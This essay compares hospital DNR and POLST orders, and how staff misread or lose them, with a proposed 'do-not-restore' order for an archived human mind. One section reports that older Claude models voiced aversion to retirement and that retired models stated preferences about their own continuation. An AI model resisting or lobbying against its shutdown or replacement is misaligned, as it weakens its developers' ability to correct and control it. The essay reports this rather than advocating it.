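When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, she said it was meant to prevent unauthorised commercial use of a dead person's name or likeness, according to TheWrap's *NY Governor Signs AI Protection Bills*. The act probably doesn't cover a widower who builds a private chatbot from his wife's messages.

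Other American statutes also restrain commercial use. By Bartholomew's count in 2024, about half the states recognised some publicity right after death, lasting from twenty years in Virginia to potentially forever in Tennessee. Massachusetts and Wisconsin had none. Most publicity laws, such as Louisiana's from 2022, cover people who never used their image commercially while alive. But data protection law gives ordinary people more protection in the countries that extend it to the dead, and Harbinja and colleagues give several examples.

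| Law | Whom it covers | What it restrains | Who decides after the death |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York (2021, amended 2025) | Performers and people whose likeness had commercial value, under the 2021 definitions | Digital replicas in audiovisual works, recordings and live music, and commercial use of a likeness | Heirs or executors |
| Louisiana (2022) | Individuals generally | Commercial use of a person's identity, including digital replicas, for fifty years | Whoever inherits the right |
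| Italy (2018 amendment) | Anyone | Use of the dead person's data, possibly including a whole ghostbot | Heirs |
| Estonia (2019) | Anyone | Processing of the dead person's data | Heirs, who can withdraw consent |
| China (2021) | Anyone | Use of the dead person's data, through rights to correct and delete it | Close relatives, unless the person arranged otherwise while alive |

All of these laws let somebody else decide, although China's gives priority to arrangements the dead person made. A do-not-restore order has to bind the heirs as well. If the archived woman's refusal depended on a law like New York's, her son could override it by signing his consent.

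### Imitating a person and restoring a mind

Ghostbots may become very hard to tell apart from people. The founder of Somnium Space, a virtual world, hopes that visitors will talk to a dead user's avatar for ten minutes without realising that it is AI. Haneman writes of replicas that recreate emotion and memory, and that may be indistinguishable from the living. But a replica can pass for a person without having any experiences. For restoration, it matters whether the replica would be somebody for whom things could go well or badly. No agreed test can settle that for a given system, and a do-not-restore order has to assume that it might be.

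On that assumption, the courts' reason for ending privacy at death no longer applies, because a restored woman could feel embarrassment, as well as fear and pain. The dead-hand objection is also much weaker, because historians and satirists can do their work without running her mind.

However, the restored mind's own interests are a new competing consideration. It might be glad to be back, and someone who favoured restoration could argue that the woman who signed the order had no right to decide for it. Whether she had that right depends partly on whether the restored mind would be the same person. If it would be a new person, the closer comparison is the rule on eggs and sperm, which gives no weight to a possible child's interest in being born. If it would be the same woman, she is more like a patient who refuses CPR and might have been grateful for it afterwards. Doctors respect that patient's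 refusal anyway. The order therefore seems to stand on either view, though someone who thinks that a possible person has a claim to exist would disagree.

Remedies would also have to change. A court can order a company to take down a ghostbot and pay damages, but it could not undo a restoration in the same way, because shutting down the restored mind might amount to killing it. A do-not-restore order therefore has to stop the custodian beforehand. The register check that Harbinja and colleagues propose would do this better than New York's system, in which heirs enforce their rights after somebody has used a replica without consent.

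Fixed terms also make less sense for archives. Grief may soften and a star's commercial value may fade within twenty or forty years, but restoring the woman against her will would wrong her as much in the sixtieth year as in the first.

A person might well want both a do-not-restore order and a "do not bot me" clause. The order would not stop a nephew from making a chatbot out of her old messages, and the clause might not stop a company from running her archive, since a court could read "bot" to mean only an imitation.

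### The recorded preferences of retired AI models

AI developers already store models that they can run again, though whether these are minds is disputed. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a developer that keeps them can bring a retired model back into use. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models when it retires them and to record any preferences they express about future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other labs.

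The comparison does not depend on the models being conscious, and Anthropic says it is uncertain about their moral status. It has acted on some of their preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a retiring model, and the company provided versions of both. Claude Opus 3, which retired on 5 January 2026, asked for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections". According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company gave the model a newsletter, which staff review before posting, and kept the model available to paying users. Anthropic did not commit to doing the same for other models.

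These are recorded wishes that the custodian may grant or refuse. If a model asked never to run again, Anthropic's commitments would require the company to record the request and keep it with the weights, but the company could still run the model the next day.

The company also influences the preferences it records. It has said that addressing models' aversion to shutdown partly involves training them to see such events more positively. Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement and newer ones much less so, and suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the lab. Whether or not that suspicion is right, an interview by the custodian that trained a model is weak evidence of what the model would have wanted without that training. A company that could alter the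 woman's archive could produce a version of her that was happy to be restored, so her refusal should rest on what she signed while alive.

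## What the order covers and how it is misread

A DNR order rules out only resuscitation. Staff often assume it rules out much more, and they sometimes mistake other documents for DNR orders. The archived woman's order could be misread in the same ways. A company can do many things with an archive short of fully restoring it, and the words "do not restore" don't specify which of these she refused.

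### The choices on the National POLST form

National POLST's 2025 model form covers CPR in Section A and other emergency treatment in Section B. Section A applies only when the patient has no pulse and is not breathing. Section B applies when the patient has a pulse, is breathing, or both, so it includes someone who has stopped breathing but still has a pulse.

In Section A the patient chooses "Yes CPR" or "No CPR". "Yes CPR" includes chest compressions, mechanical ventilation and defibrillation (an electric shock to correct the heart's rhythm). "No CPR" rules out compressions and every kind of defibrillator, including the automated ones in public places. Section B offers three levels of treatment.

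| Level in Section B | Goal | What staff may do | Choice in Section A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full treatments | Sustain life by all medically effective means | Any suitable medical or surgical treatment, including intensive care | Yes CPR or No CPR |
| Selective treatments | Restore function, avoiding intensive care if possible | Antibiotics, intravenous fluids, pressurised air through a mask; hospital if needed | No CPR only |
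| Comfort-focused treatments | Maximise comfort and allow natural death | Oxygen, suction, medication for comfort; hospital only if comfort is impossible where the patient is | No CPR only |

When a patient chooses both "No CPR" and "Full Treatments", doctors do everything they can while the patient's heart is beating and let the patient die if it stops. The combination can look like a contradiction, but the two orders apply to different conditions. For example, a man with severe lung disease who catches pneumonia might accept a ventilator and intensive care because he has a fair chance of going home afterwards, and still refuse CPR because he would be unlikely to survive it in good shape.

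"Yes CPR" does not make sense with comfort-focused care. A patient whose heart restarts will probably need a ventilator and intensive care, which comfort-focused care is meant to avoid. Staff would also have to leave a failing heart untreated until it stopped, and then try to restart it. Anyone who chooses "Yes CPR" on the National POLST form must therefore also choose "Full Treatments".

Many people refuse CPR but accept other treatment. *Changes Over Time in the Oregon Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment Registry* covers people with registered forms who died in 2015 and 2016. About 87 percent had a DNR order, but only 52 percent had asked for comfort measures alone, so more than a third must have refused CPR while accepting something beyond comfort care.

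The POLST form has a free-text section for matters such as dialysis, with a warning that ambulance crews' protocols may prevent them from following orders written there. Another section covers feeding tubes and includes a box for "no decision made". If any section is incomplete, staff must presume nothing about the patient's preferences and provide the standard of care.

POLST forms often have blank sections. For *Decisions by Default* (2017), Clemency, Cordes and colleagues collected 100 forms that had arrived with patients at a New York emergency department. Of these, 69 had at least one blank section, though New York's version of POLST has more sections than the National form. Of the 78 patients with DNR orders, 34 had no order about the general level of treatment.

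California has a different rule for blanks. On EMSA's form, *Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment (POLST)* (2017), any section left incomplete implies full treatment. In an emergency the two rules probably lead to the same care, since crews without clear orders treat as aggressively as they can. But the National rule leaves the patient's wishes open instead of treating a blank as an order, so a doctor who has time has a reason to ask.

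Clemency and colleagues also looked for contradictory orders. Three of the 22 patients who wanted CPR had asked for limited treatment otherwise, a combination that the National form now excludes. The researchers also counted a DNR order with no limits on other treatment as a contradiction, though the National form expressly allows it. If people who study these forms see a conflict there, a paramedic in a hurry may well see one too.

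### Living wills read as DNR orders

In an Alabama emergency room, a nurse told the doctor, Monica Williams-Murphy, not to resuscitate an unconscious 78-year-old because he had a living will. The document actually asked staff to do everything possible, and someone had ticked the box approving CPR. Williams-Murphy revived him. He turned out to have a urinary tract infection and recovered within days, according to KFF Health News' *That ‘Living Will’ You Signed?*

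Ferdinando Mirarchi, an emergency physician, has studied this mistake in a series of surveys called TRIAD. The second, *TRIAD II* (Mirarchi, Kalantzis and colleagues, 2009), presented a living will to ambulance staff at a training event. Of the 127 who completed the survey, 90 percent concluded that the patient's code status was DNR, and 92 percent took DNR to mean comfort or end-of-life care. Someone who makes both mistakes will read a living will as a refusal of nearly all treatment, even though the document normally takes effect only when the person is terminally ill or permanently unconscious.

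The staff then decided how to treat three imaginary patients who needed lifesaving care. Adding the words "full code" to the living will raised the share who would put a breathing tube into one patient from 15 to 56 percent. The share who would defibrillate the other two rose from 40 to 59 percent and from 36 to 65 percent. Stating explicitly what the patient accepted clearly helped, though many respondents still would not give the treatment.

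*Continuing Confusion Over Advance Directives* (Gallegos, 2012) reports that 78 percent of physicians in the *TRIAD III* survey misread living wills as DNR orders. Emergency physicians made the mistake slightly more often than family doctors. The survey drew 768 responses from teaching institutions in 34 states.

POLST forms should prevent this, because they contain orders. For *TRIAD VI* and *TRIAD VII*, both published in 2015, Mirarchi's team asked 223 emergency physicians and 1,069 ambulance staff in Pennsylvania how they would treat imaginary patients with completed POLST forms. The team counted a scenario as settled only if 95 percent of respondents agreed, as Relias Media's *Study* explains. Only the combination of "CPR" and "full treatment" met that standard. When the form combined DNR with comfort measures only, the clearest refusal available, 10 percent of the physicians and 15 percent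 of the ambulance staff would still have performed CPR.

### When the patient refuses CPR and accepts other treatment

Mixed orders cause the most trouble. In *Emergency medical service interpretation of Physician Orders for Life-Sustaining Treatment (POLST)* (2022), Breyre, Vertelney and colleagues gave the TRIAD cases to 196 ambulance staff in the San Francisco Bay Area, using California forms. In each case, an imaginary patient goes into cardiac arrest and the respondent decides whether the form calls for resuscitation.

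| Orders on the form | Respondents who identified the CPR order correctly |
|---|---|
| Attempt CPR, full treatment | 95% |
| DNR, selective treatment | 86% |
| DNR, comfort-focused treatment | 86% |
| DNR, full treatment (cardiac arrest, two nearly identical cases) | 65% and 69% |
| DNR, full treatment (respiratory arrest) | 45% |

The 45 percent figure is less alarming than it looks, because it is unclear from the case description whether the patient's heart stopped. He was an 87-year-old man with a pulse of 130 who "went into respiratory arrest". California's CPR section, like the National one, applies only if the patient has no pulse. If his heart was still beating, the order for full treatment applied, and a paramedic who put in a breathing tube was following the form. The two cardiac arrest cases are better evidence. In those, about a third of staff failed to recognise a plain DNR order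 when the next section called for full treatment.

Some staff recognised the order without knowing what it ruled out. In the first cardiac arrest case, 19 percent of those who correctly chose DNR would still have defibrillated the patient. Experts have also disagreed about whether refusing CPR rules out defibrillation. KFF Health News describes a TRIAD case in which a 70-year-old with heart disease had refused CPR but accepted limited treatment, including defibrillation. Three-quarters of the 223 physicians would not have shocked him, which KFF Health News treats as a mistake because it considers defibrillation separate from CPR. Breyre and colleagues counted withholding the shock as correct when they reused the case, and the 2025 National form would support them. Some of the confusion in these surveys therefore came from forms that did not define CPR.

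Paramedics do much better when the patient is not in cardiac arrest. In *Paramedic use of the Physician Order for Life-Sustaining Treatment (POLST)*, Breyre, Sporer and colleagues (2022) tested 118 California paramedics on six such scenarios. In every one, at least 96 percent correctly named the level of treatment on the form. They were less sure how to act on it. One patient was a 43-year-old woman in hospice care who was short of breath and wanted her symptoms treated, but did not want to go to hospital. About one in ten paramedics would have taken her to hospital anyway. About 58 percent would have left her at home but recorded her decision as "against medical advice", although it agreed with her doctor's orders. Afterwards, 36 percent said they found POLST confusing. Only 40 percent had formal training in it.

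Some Japanese hospital staff read DNR orders too broadly and withhold other treatment as well. Kuroda and colleagues describe a 2016 survey in which 22 to 33 percent of hospital doctors, depending on the scenario, said they would withhold life-sustaining measures other than CPR from a patient with a DNR order. In a 2017 survey of 595 members of the intensive care society, 79 percent recommended withholding dialysis. Both surveys asked about hypothetical cases, but in 2020 the ethics committee chairs of 104 of 188 hospitals reported real cases in which staff had withheld or withdrawn other treatment because of a DNR order. That figure counts hospitals with at least one case, so it doesn't show how often this happens or how many of the patients would have objected.

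Guidelines agree that a DNR order concerns CPR alone. It is harder to establish that misreading one causes deaths. *Further deliberating the relationship between do-not-resuscitate and the increased risk of death* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that surgical intensive care patients in Taiwan with DNR orders were 2.4 times as likely to die there as comparable patients without them. The comparison adjusted for how ill patients were on admission, but they signed the orders an average of 17 days later. By then many were probably much sicker, and Chen and colleagues reject the conclusion that the orders caused the deaths.

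### How far to trust the surveys

Almost all of this evidence comes from hypothetical cases. Respondents can't question the family or see the patient, and they have less reason than a real paramedic to reread the form, though a real paramedic may not have the form at all.

Mirarchi also has a commercial interest in the problem. He founded the Institute on HealthCare Directives, which helps people record video statements of their wishes, according to KFF Health News. He also started MIDEO, a company that records and stores legally binding video directives (ThinkAdvisor's *Firm Puts Patients' Health Care Wishes on Video* (2023)). His later surveys found benefits from video. In *TRIAD VIII*, Mirarchi, Cooney and colleagues invited 1,366 physicians to judge nine scenarios, some with a patient's video message and some without. The physicians reached 95 percent agreement on code status in two scenarios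 when they had only documents and in four when they also had videos, which left five scenarios below that level even with video.

The evidence for these misreadings does not come from him alone. Breyre and colleagues, who declared no conflict of interest, found similar confusion seven years after the Pennsylvania surveys, though they reused his cases and so may have repeated their faults. *A content and quality analysis on open online platform videos*, published in April 2026, cites recent studies in which 30 to 70 percent of health professionals wrongly thought that a DNR order limits other care.

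Records of real patients are more reassuring than the surveys. Pennsylvania requires hospitals to report safety problems, and in 2016 they reported nearly 100 mix-ups over code status. Staff resuscitated 29 patients against their wishes and failed to resuscitate two who had wanted it. They caught the other mistakes in time. The official in charge thought the count was probably too low, but even several times as many would be far fewer than one might expect from the surveys. *Relationship of POLST to Hospitalization and ICU Care Among Nursing Home Residents* found that Californians with orders for less intensive care went to hospital less often and spent fewer days in intensive care. Residents with no form used as much hospital care as those whose forms requested CPR and full treatment.

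It seems that POLST forms usually steer care toward what the patient chose, and that staff misread them often enough to justify better wording. The bioethicist Arthur Derse told KFF Health News that people with one of these documents are more likely to have their wishes followed than people without one.

### Finding, understanding and acting on the order

The wording varies from state to state. Miles, Catron and colleagues (2026), in *Finding, understanding, and acting on CPR orders*, compared the printed forms of 51 American jurisdictions. They divided the reader's work into three tasks:

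1. Find the CPR order on a crowded page. The researchers measured how much of the upper part of the page the CPR box occupies (about 14 percent on the National form) and how densely the words are packed.
2. Understand when the order applies. Most forms describe roughly the same condition, but the terms differ, and some readers must consult other sections to work out the meaning. The researchers did not accept "unresponsive" as a substitute for "no pulse", since an unresponsive person may have a beating heart.
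3. Act on the order. After "Yes CPR", the forms name familiar steps such as compressions. After "No CPR", they mostly repeat that staff should not resuscitate, with few words about the care a dying person still needs.

Miles and colleagues call this last problem an "action-language gap". It could help explain why staff read DNR as "do not treat", since a reader who finds only a prohibition has to guess what is still allowed. But the study examined documents and did not test readers, so it cannot show that a form with more instructions would lead to fewer mistakes. Miles and colleagues also decline to rank the forms.

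### What a custodian can do with an archive

A do-not-restore order that only prohibited restoration would have the same gap. A cautious custodian might think the order also forbade making backups, or might stop maintaining an archive that nobody was allowed to run. A less cautious one might assume the order permitted anything short of full restoration. To rule out both readings, the order has to distinguish at least seven acts. All of them are hypothetical for a human mind, though the first three are routine for ordinary data.

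Copying duplicates the data exactly. It protects the archive against a disk failure, but another person could run any of the copies. Format conversion rewrites the data so that newer equipment can read them. An archive may need this every few decades, but it carries an easily overlooked risk, because conversion can make an obsolete file runnable again. Integrity checking tests whether the data have changed, usually with a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file. If someone recalculates it years later and gets a different number, the file has changed.

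Reading memories without running the mind would mean analysing the stored structure to recover what the person knew or experienced, such as a face or a password. Nobody knows whether this is possible. If it is, it might not cause anyone to experience anything, but it would be a gross intrusion on someone who had agreed only to have their brain's structure studied.

The other three acts involve running something. In a partial simulation, a researcher runs one component, perhaps the part that handles vision, without the rest. It is uncertain whether that would involve any experience, and there is no obvious point at which a collection of running parts becomes a mind. A brief test run activates the whole mind for a short time, while full restoration activates it with no planned end.

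Even a brief test run is restoration, because the whole mind is active in it, though it may sound like a compromise. A fast computer might also fit hours of experience into a few seconds, and an engineer who restarted the same file after each test could put the person through the same awakening hundreds of times.

### A draft form

The form below records that the woman agreed to have her archive stored for medical research but refuses to have any of it run.

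| Act | Her order | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Allow | Only to replace a lost or failing copy, and with this order attached |
| Format conversion | Allow | Keep the original, and do not prepare the new version for running |
| Integrity checking | Allow | Compare data only |
| Reading memories | Forbid | Includes searches for a single fact |
| Partial simulation | Forbid | Any component, at any speed |
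| Brief test run | Forbid | Any length of time |
| Full restoration | Forbid | Any purpose, including asking whether she still refuses |

Four instructions would go with it:

1. "Running" means calculating how any part of the mind would change from one moment to the next.
2. If a request fits more than one line, follow the stricter one.
3. A blank line gives no permission. Refer the request to whoever issued the order, and go on storing the archive in the meantime.
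4. After refusing a request, keep the archive in good condition. This order is not an instruction to neglect or delete it.

The definition of "running" is meant to prevent the kind of misreading that a definition of CPR should have prevented in the defibrillation case. The third instruction follows neither of the POLST rules about blanks, because a paramedic can fall back on ordinary treatment, but archives have no equivalent, and a custodian has time to wait for an answer. The fourth instruction tells the custodian what to do after saying no.

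A printed version would also have to exclude combinations that make no sense, as the National form does with "Yes CPR" and comfort care. *Partial Codes Risk Whole Confusion*, a study of orders at a children's hospital, found that people choosing freely from a list sometimes allowed drugs to restart the heart but forbade chest compressions, without which the drugs do little good. Someone filling in an archive form could likewise allow conversion but forbid integrity checks, so nobody could tell whether the conversion had ruined the file. They could also forbid full restoration but allow test runs, perhaps without realising that a test run would wake them.

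### "Verify that the archive still works"

Suppose the second company, which holds the copy, is replacing its storage system. Its engineers convert the file to a new format and ask permission to "verify that the archive still works". This appears to be integrity checking, which the woman allowed.

The engineers have a real difficulty, though, because conversion changes the file on purpose and the old checksum won't match even if nothing went wrong. They propose to spend two seconds running the part of the archive that recognises faces, showing it a photograph of her husband to see whether it responds, and they might sincerely call this a check.

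The draft form does not allow the company to run this test. Calculating how part of her mind changes over time is a partial simulation, so the stricter line applies. The company can instead convert the new file back into the old format and compare the result with the original. A match would show that the conversion had lost nothing. It would not prove that a future machine could run the archive, but a woman who has refused restoration does not need that assurance. If the files differ, the company still has the original.

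The draft form has no line for measuring the archive's structure, and a second request shows why it needs one. A university wants to count the connections between cells in the region that stores memories, relying on her earlier consent to medical research. It would not run anything or try to recover her memories. A cautious custodian might still refuse because the project involves memory, much as the Japanese doctors withheld dialysis. A less cautious one might approve it along with another project that decodes faces from the same connections.

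Clemency and colleagues found that patients had written extra instructions on 76 percent of the New York POLST forms, most often about dialysis and blood transfusions. They similarly advised designers to consider adding the most common requests as boxes. Each new line makes a form slower to read, but this matters less in a data centre than in an ambulance. The designers of an archive form could also test it on the people who would have to use it, which Miles and colleagues did not do. They could give storage engineers a dozen invented requests and count how many engineers would approve the two-second test.

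## Recording the order and carrying it between institutions

However clearly the woman's order is written, storage engineers who have never seen it could still run her archive. The designers of POLST meant the form to travel with the patient, but staff copy it, scan it, type it into other systems and sometimes lose it.

### From the refrigerator to the nursing home

Suppose a man with advanced heart failure has chosen "No CPR" and selective treatments on a POLST form. One night he cannot catch his breath, and his wife calls an ambulance. He spends a few hours in an emergency department and a week on a ward, then goes to a nursing home to recover. Staff must record his order again at almost every stop.

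| Where he is | What people write, copy or enter | How they can lose the order |
|---|---|---|
| Home | He and a clinician sign the form, and he sticks it on the refrigerator. In some states the clinician also sends a copy to a registry. | He puts the form in a drawer, or the clinician forgets the registry. |
| Ambulance | The crew reads the form and takes it along. | The crew cannot find it, or leaves it behind. |
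| Emergency department | A clerk scans the form, and a doctor enters a code status in the hospital's record. | The doctor never opens the scan, so he stays "full code". |
| Ward | Nurses copy the code status onto handover sheets and perhaps a wristband. | The sheet, the band and the record disagree. |
| Nursing home | The hospital sends the form with him, and a nurse turns it into the home's own orders. | The form stays at the hospital. |

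The paper form works best at home, in plain view. Susan Tolle, a co-founder of Oregon's programme, recalled in H&HN's *Electronic Registry Upgrade Helps Fosters Greater Compliance with Patient End-of-life Wishes* (2017) that crews sometimes could not find the form, and concluded that the system has to be "paper and electronic at the same time". Oregon accepts photocopies, faxes and electronically signed forms (Oregon POLST, 2023), so a patient can keep one copy on the refrigerator and carry another.

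Nursing homes depend on other institutions to send the POLST form. *Implementation of Physician Orders for Life Sustaining Treatment in Nursing Homes* (Wenger, Citko and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of California nursing homes in 2010, about eighteen months after the state introduced POLST. About 280 homes replied, roughly half of those asked. Of these, 62 percent reported difficulty retrieving original forms from other facilities, while only 7 percent reported difficulty following the orders and 6 percent difficulty getting ambulance crews to follow them. Nearly every home had a set place to keep the forms.

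Far more of these homes had trouble getting hold of the form than following it. The survey recorded whether homes had encountered each problem, not how often, and the programme was new, so retrieval may have improved since.

Hospitals can lose track of even their own orders. Turnbull, Ning and colleagues (2019), in *Demonstrating the impact of POLST forms on hospital care*, identified 1,507 patients who left Johns Hopkins Hospital between 2013 and 2015 with an order against CPR, a breathing tube or both. Within 30 days, 124 of them came back unexpectedly. The hospital's electronic record did not include the orders from Maryland's version of the POLST form, so patients were full code again unless they or a relative produced a valid copy or a doctor wrote a new order. Only 30 of the 124 arrived with a valid form.

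Most of the 124 patients could communicate or had someone with them who could speak for them. Among these patients, doctors wrote a new order somewhat sooner for those with the form (a median of 16.4 hours, compared with 25.4 without it), but the difference could be due to chance. Twelve patients could not communicate and had come alone. Five of them had the form, and all five had a new order within three hours. The other seven waited a median of about a day (the paper gives both 21.2 and 27.1 hours), and two of them never got an order.

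Twelve patients are too few to measure the effect precisely, and nobody died while waiting. But during that time, the seven could have been given treatment they had refused at the same hospital less than a month before.

After a doctor enters the order, the hospital may hold it in several places. *Inconsistent code status documentation* (2015) describes frequent gaps and contradictions between poorly connected records, especially for elderly patients and those receiving comfort care. In 2007 Niraj Sehgal and Robert Wachter published a survey of 69 nursing executives at academic medical centres. Some hospitals recorded DNR status in the paper chart, others in the electronic record or on a wristband, and many used some combination, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Identification of inpatient DNR status* (2010). MDedge's *DNR dilemma* reports that more than 70 percent of the executives could recall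 problems caused by confusion over a DNR order.

Moving a patient between hospitals adds another risk. Some hospitals define a DNR order more narrowly than others, as *Ethical concerns with variation in hospitals' code status options* points out, so a doctor who copies the order word for word may still change its meaning.

### The yellow wristband

A coloured wristband lets a nurse identify a DNR order in an emergency without searching the record, provided that everyone reads the colour the same way. Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Use of Color-Coded Patient Wristbands Creates Unnecessary Risk* (2005) describes a nurse who worked at two nearby hospitals. Yellow meant DNR at one and "restricted extremity" (an arm that staff should not use for drawing blood or placing a drip) at the other. The nurse mistakenly put a yellow band on a patient at the hospital where it meant DNR. When the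 patient's heart stopped, clinicians nearly withheld resuscitation, but a colleague noticed the error and they revived the patient.

The state's patient-safety reporting system then surveyed hospitals and surgical centres, and 139 replied, about a third of the total. Of these, 21 used wristbands to show DNR status. About half of the 21 used blue, and others used purple, yellow, pink or red. Elsewhere in the state, a blue band could mean diabetes, a pacemaker or a risk of falling. Only four of the 21 put words or a symbol on their DNR bands. Patients also arrived wearing charity bracelets, such as the yellow "Live Strong" ones, and only a third of all the facilities required patients to remove them. One team had made the opposite mistake, resuscitating a patient against orders because nobody had put on the DNR band that the doctor had asked for.

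*State task force develops protocols for wristbands* (2006) reports that a task force of 11 Pennsylvania hospitals responded with shared protocols. The task force chose blue wristbands for DNR, while a group of western states chose purple. Sacks (2006), in *Letters to the Editor*, objected that even a statewide standard would not be enough, because doctors at the Philadelphia hospital where she directed patient safety might also work fifteen minutes away in New Jersey or Delaware.

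Two years later, the American Hospital Association's *Implementing Standardized Colors for Patient Alert Wristbands* (2008) asked hospitals nationwide to consider purple for DNR, yellow for a risk of falling and red for allergies. By then more than 25 state hospital associations had issued voluntary guidelines. According to Penn State, Pennsylvania hospitals also eventually adopted purple, with pink for a restricted extremity. Many hospitals now use the national scheme, according to County Health Rankings' *Hospital wristband color standardization*.

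The association advised hospitals that already used one of these colours for something else to stop using it for about six months before introducing the new meaning, presumably so that staff would lose the old habit. It also warned that a band is only an alert and staff should always check the chart, because a patient's status can change during a stay. That advice is sensible, but a nurse whose patient has just collapsed has little time to check a chart.

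### Oregon's registry

In 2009 Oregon opened the first 24-hour electronic POLST registry in the United States, as OHSU's *New Oregon POLST registry now accepting forms from across the state* (2009) announced. OHSU is Oregon Health & Science University, where the programme is based. The legislature required the state's health authority to run the registry, under Oregon Revised Statutes' *Establishment of registry* (2009). Three sets of regulations, Oregon Administrative Rules' *Submission of POLST Forms*, *Access to the Registry* and *Scope and Applicability*, set out how it works:

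1. The clinician who signs a form must send it to the registry, unless the patient opts out. Clinicians must also report any revocation they know about. Anyone else may send in a form or a revocation.
2. Registry staff check that the form includes the patient's full name and date of birth, the CPR order, the signer's printed name and the date. If anything is missing, they ask the sender to complete it.
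3. Staff enter the orders in the database. They then write to the patient and the clinician, if the form gives their contact details, so that either can report a mistake.
4. In an emergency, an ambulance crew or hospital team telephones the registry's communications centre, which tells them whether the patient has a form and what the orders are.
5. After a revocation, staff remove the form from the active database but keep it for documentation and research.

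Nursing homes and hospices may also request a patient's orders, but they receive them in writing rather than by telephone. Anyone who acts in good faith on the registry's information is immune from civil and criminal liability, so a crew can rely on a phone call when withholding CPR. Anyone who obtains the information without authority may face a $500 penalty.

Oregon makes clinicians responsible for registering POLST forms, so sick patients do not have to remember to do it. Its registry is also easier to search than many advance directive databases. Tolle told Medical Ethics Advisor's *Oregon POLST registry secures 18,000 forms* that those databases tend to require a PIN that only the patient has, which an unconscious patient cannot provide. Oregon's staff can search by other personal details, but must then confirm they have found the right person.

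The call centre received 322 calls in the registry's first 11 months, about one a day. Ambulance services made 45 percent of them and emergency departments 31 percent, according to Science Codex's *Oregon's POLST program expands to provide patients with more control*. KFF Health News' *In Oregon, End-of-Life Wishes Are Just A Click Away* reports that the registry held 172,000 active forms by about 2017. The state was then paying about $380,000 a year to run it, or a little over two dollars per form.

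By then OHSU had connected its own medical records to the registry. Before that, its clinicians could see only the 16,000 forms completed within their own hospital system. Afterward they could open any form in the state with one click, and they did so nearly 14,000 times within months. The clicks are not directly comparable with the calls, since a click might come from a routine appointment, while a call usually came from an emergency. Neither figure measures how often a search found a form. Still, clinicians seem to look at orders much more when the orders are in the record they already have open.

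*Oregon POLST Being Completed More Often and Earlier* found that 45 percent of Oregonians who died in 2015 and 2016 had a form in the registry, up from about 31 percent of those who died in 2010 and 2011. The figure should never reach 100 percent, because POLST is voluntary and many people die without having been seriously ill.

### Connecting one record system to another

Most states have not caught up with Oregon. White (2026) recalls in *Why America Still Can't Honor End-of-Life Wishes* that only two states had registries mature enough to use at scale in 2018, while about two dozen were still building theirs. He finds that states still face many of the same problems. A patient who sees three specialists may have the same POLST form in three systems, as a scanned page in one and as structured data in another. Some states have also built a central platform without long-term funding and then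 lost the platform.

A common format would help. The health data standards organisation HL7 publishes one called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which lets one system send another a coded entry for "No CPR" instead of a picture of a form. White argues, however, that the technology for moving data already exists, but states have not settled how to capture and standardise POLST orders. If a clinic has only a scan, someone still has to turn it into coded entries and may make a mistake.

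MyDirectives (2025), a company that stores advance directives, announced in a press release that hospitals outside Oregon could retrieve the state's forms as of December 2025 through Carequality and eHealth Exchange, two national networks for sharing medical records. In a slide for a meeting of eHealth Exchange (2026), the company claims that the directives and portable orders it stores are accessible in every state.

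Each hospital still has to connect its own system, and when the company made the announcement, St. Charles was the only Oregon health system that had done so. Justin Keller, who directs the state's health technology partnership, said emergency staff were still asking for POLST forms despite earlier efforts to connect them. The company's store receives more than a million queries a week, but that figure presumably includes searches that find nothing.

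English health services have tried to share a wider set of end-of-life records, including care plans and medication. Petrova, Riley and colleagues (2016), in *Crash course in EPaCCS (Electronic Palliative Care Coordination Systems)*, count more than 4,600 teams and settings that London's system had to involve, from ambulance services to care homes. Most developers chose between two designs, both with drawbacks. A separate website was open to everyone but required a second log-in and made staff type everything twice. A system built into the most common local software avoided both problems but disadvantaged people who used other software.

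At the end of 2014 London's system covered only about 17 percent of the people it was meant for. Among those who died with a preferred place of death on record, 78 percent died there. That figure may not be due to the system, since people who get a care plan may differ from those who don't. A national evaluation found no statistically significant difference in hospital admissions or deaths at home between areas with and without such systems.

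### Across state lines

ACEP Now, a magazine for emergency physicians, has stated that POLST orders are not portable from state to state. Tark and colleagues, who compared programmes across the country, argued in 2019 that differences between the forms made transfer unlikely.

Jimenez, Dotson and Tolle (2019), in *Response to Tark et al*, replied that this was not Oregon's experience. They knew of no case in which professionals in a neighbouring state had failed to respect an Oregon form that was available to them, although people who live near the state's borders often cross them for care. Idaho calls its form POST and Washington prints its own in a different colour, but these differences had not mattered, because each form has one section on CPR and another on general treatment.

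The reply is persuasive about Oregon's neighbours but much less so about the rest of the country. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge that Oregon, Washington, Idaho and California all have well-developed programmes, that Oregon has laws recognising orders from other states, and that they had not seen anyone try to use a very different form in Oregon. All three worked at the university that runs Oregon's programme, and a hospital in Idaho that ignored a form would have had little reason to tell them.

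Familiarity with POLST probably matters more than the layout of the form. Jimenez and colleagues point out that ambulance crews in a state with no protocol for honouring POLST will not follow a form from any state, including their own. Differences in layout may also be shrinking, since AANP reported in 2025 that most states had adopted the current POLST terminology.

Oregon's registry accepts forms for people who live outside the state, but the clinician who signs must be licensed or otherwise permitted to practise in Oregon. A Washington resident who sees only Washington doctors therefore generally cannot be in the registry.

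### An order attached to every copy

The woman's archive can be in several places at once, so her order should be stored in the same package of data, where anyone who copies the archive will copy the order too. This would prevent the most common problem in the Californian nursing homes, which was residents arriving without their forms. The order would be most at risk during format conversion, because a program that doesn't recognise it might leave it out of the new file. When engineers check that a conversion has preserved her data, they should also check that the order is still there.

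An attached order is missing from any copy made before she signed it. If the second company received its copy two years before she signed, it has a complete copy with no record of her refusal. The same problem would arise if the first company's main system failed and its staff recovered the archive from a ten-year-old backup. They would have her mind without her order, much as Johns Hopkins readmitted patients without the orders it had written for them a few weeks before.

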